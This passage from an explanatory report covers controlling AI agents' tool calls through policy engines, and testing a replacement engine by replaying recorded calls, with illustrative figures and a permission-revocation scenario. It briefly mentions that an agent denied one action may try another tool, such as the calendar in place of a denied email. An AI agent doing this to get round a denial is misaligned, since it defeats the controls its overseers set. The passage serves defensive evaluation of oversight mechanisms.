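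The records gateway can't detect what a supplier's agent does with patient data after reading it, so the group has to limit what each agent can read and use the contract to require logs and prompt reports of incidents. Surapani and colleagues note that whoever operates a tool or service pays for the additional checks, while someone else gets most of the benefit. A supplier is therefore unlikely to provide detailed evidence unless the group makes it a condition of purchase. The group could ask for TRACE records, but it should not rely on them until the specification has been in use for longer.

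### Testing whether a policy engine is replaceable

Both organisations can test a claim of replaceability before they depend on it. The most practical test is to swap the policy engine in a trial and compare the verdicts on recorded tool calls:

1. For a month, record every fact that the current engine receives, along with its verdict.
2. Write the same policies for the new engine, and count the hours this takes.
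3. Send the recorded facts to the new engine, with no connection to any real tool.
4. Have a person review every call on which the engines disagree.

Because ACS keeps no memory between calls, replaying them is fairly easy, and Microsoft provides sample snapshots with expected verdicts for testing this. The recording has to include the results of any content filters, since a filter may give a different score the second time. ACS's redacted logs aren't enough for replay, so the company would have to save the full facts separately and protect them like any other personal data.

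The results of a trial with 10,000 calls might look like this, with invented figures:

| | New engine allows | New engine denies |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine allowed | 9,700 | 60 |
| Old engine denied | 15 | 225 |

The engines agree on 99.25% of calls, but an engine that allowed everything would agree with the old one on 97.6%, because most calls are harmless. More importantly, the new engine allowed 15 (6.25%) of the 240 calls that the old one denied. It also denied 60 calls that the old one allowed, which could interrupt legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always omit such false denials.

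A disagreement may come from a mistake in the old policy rather than in the new engine. Even perfect agreement is limited evidence that the new engine is correct. If it had denied all 240 calls, the company could be about 95% confident that it would wrongly allow no more than 1.25% of similar calls (3 ÷ 240). The recordings also probably contain few real attacks, so the company should add some of its own. In one scenario from Surapani and colleagues, a user gives an agent an hour of access to a database and withdraws it after 45 minutes. The system must allow queries made before the withdrawal and deny one at minute 50.

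ACS's reason codes let the company separate errors from real denials, and it should do this before comparing the old and new engines. If the new engine lacks a verdict that the old one had, such as "escalate", the company should count the hours spent replacing that verdict as part of the effort of switching.

A replay can't show how an agent would behave after a different verdict. If the new engine denies an email, the agent may give up, ask the user or try the calendar instead, and the recording won't contain what it does next. The company can therefore follow the replay with a short live trial on a low-risk agent. Microsoft's *Tutorial 08 — OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* describes a mode that uses several engines at once, which could help in the trial. At first, only the old engine's verdict should take effect. The company can then let the new engine decide for that one agent and keep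 the old one ready in case it has to switch back.
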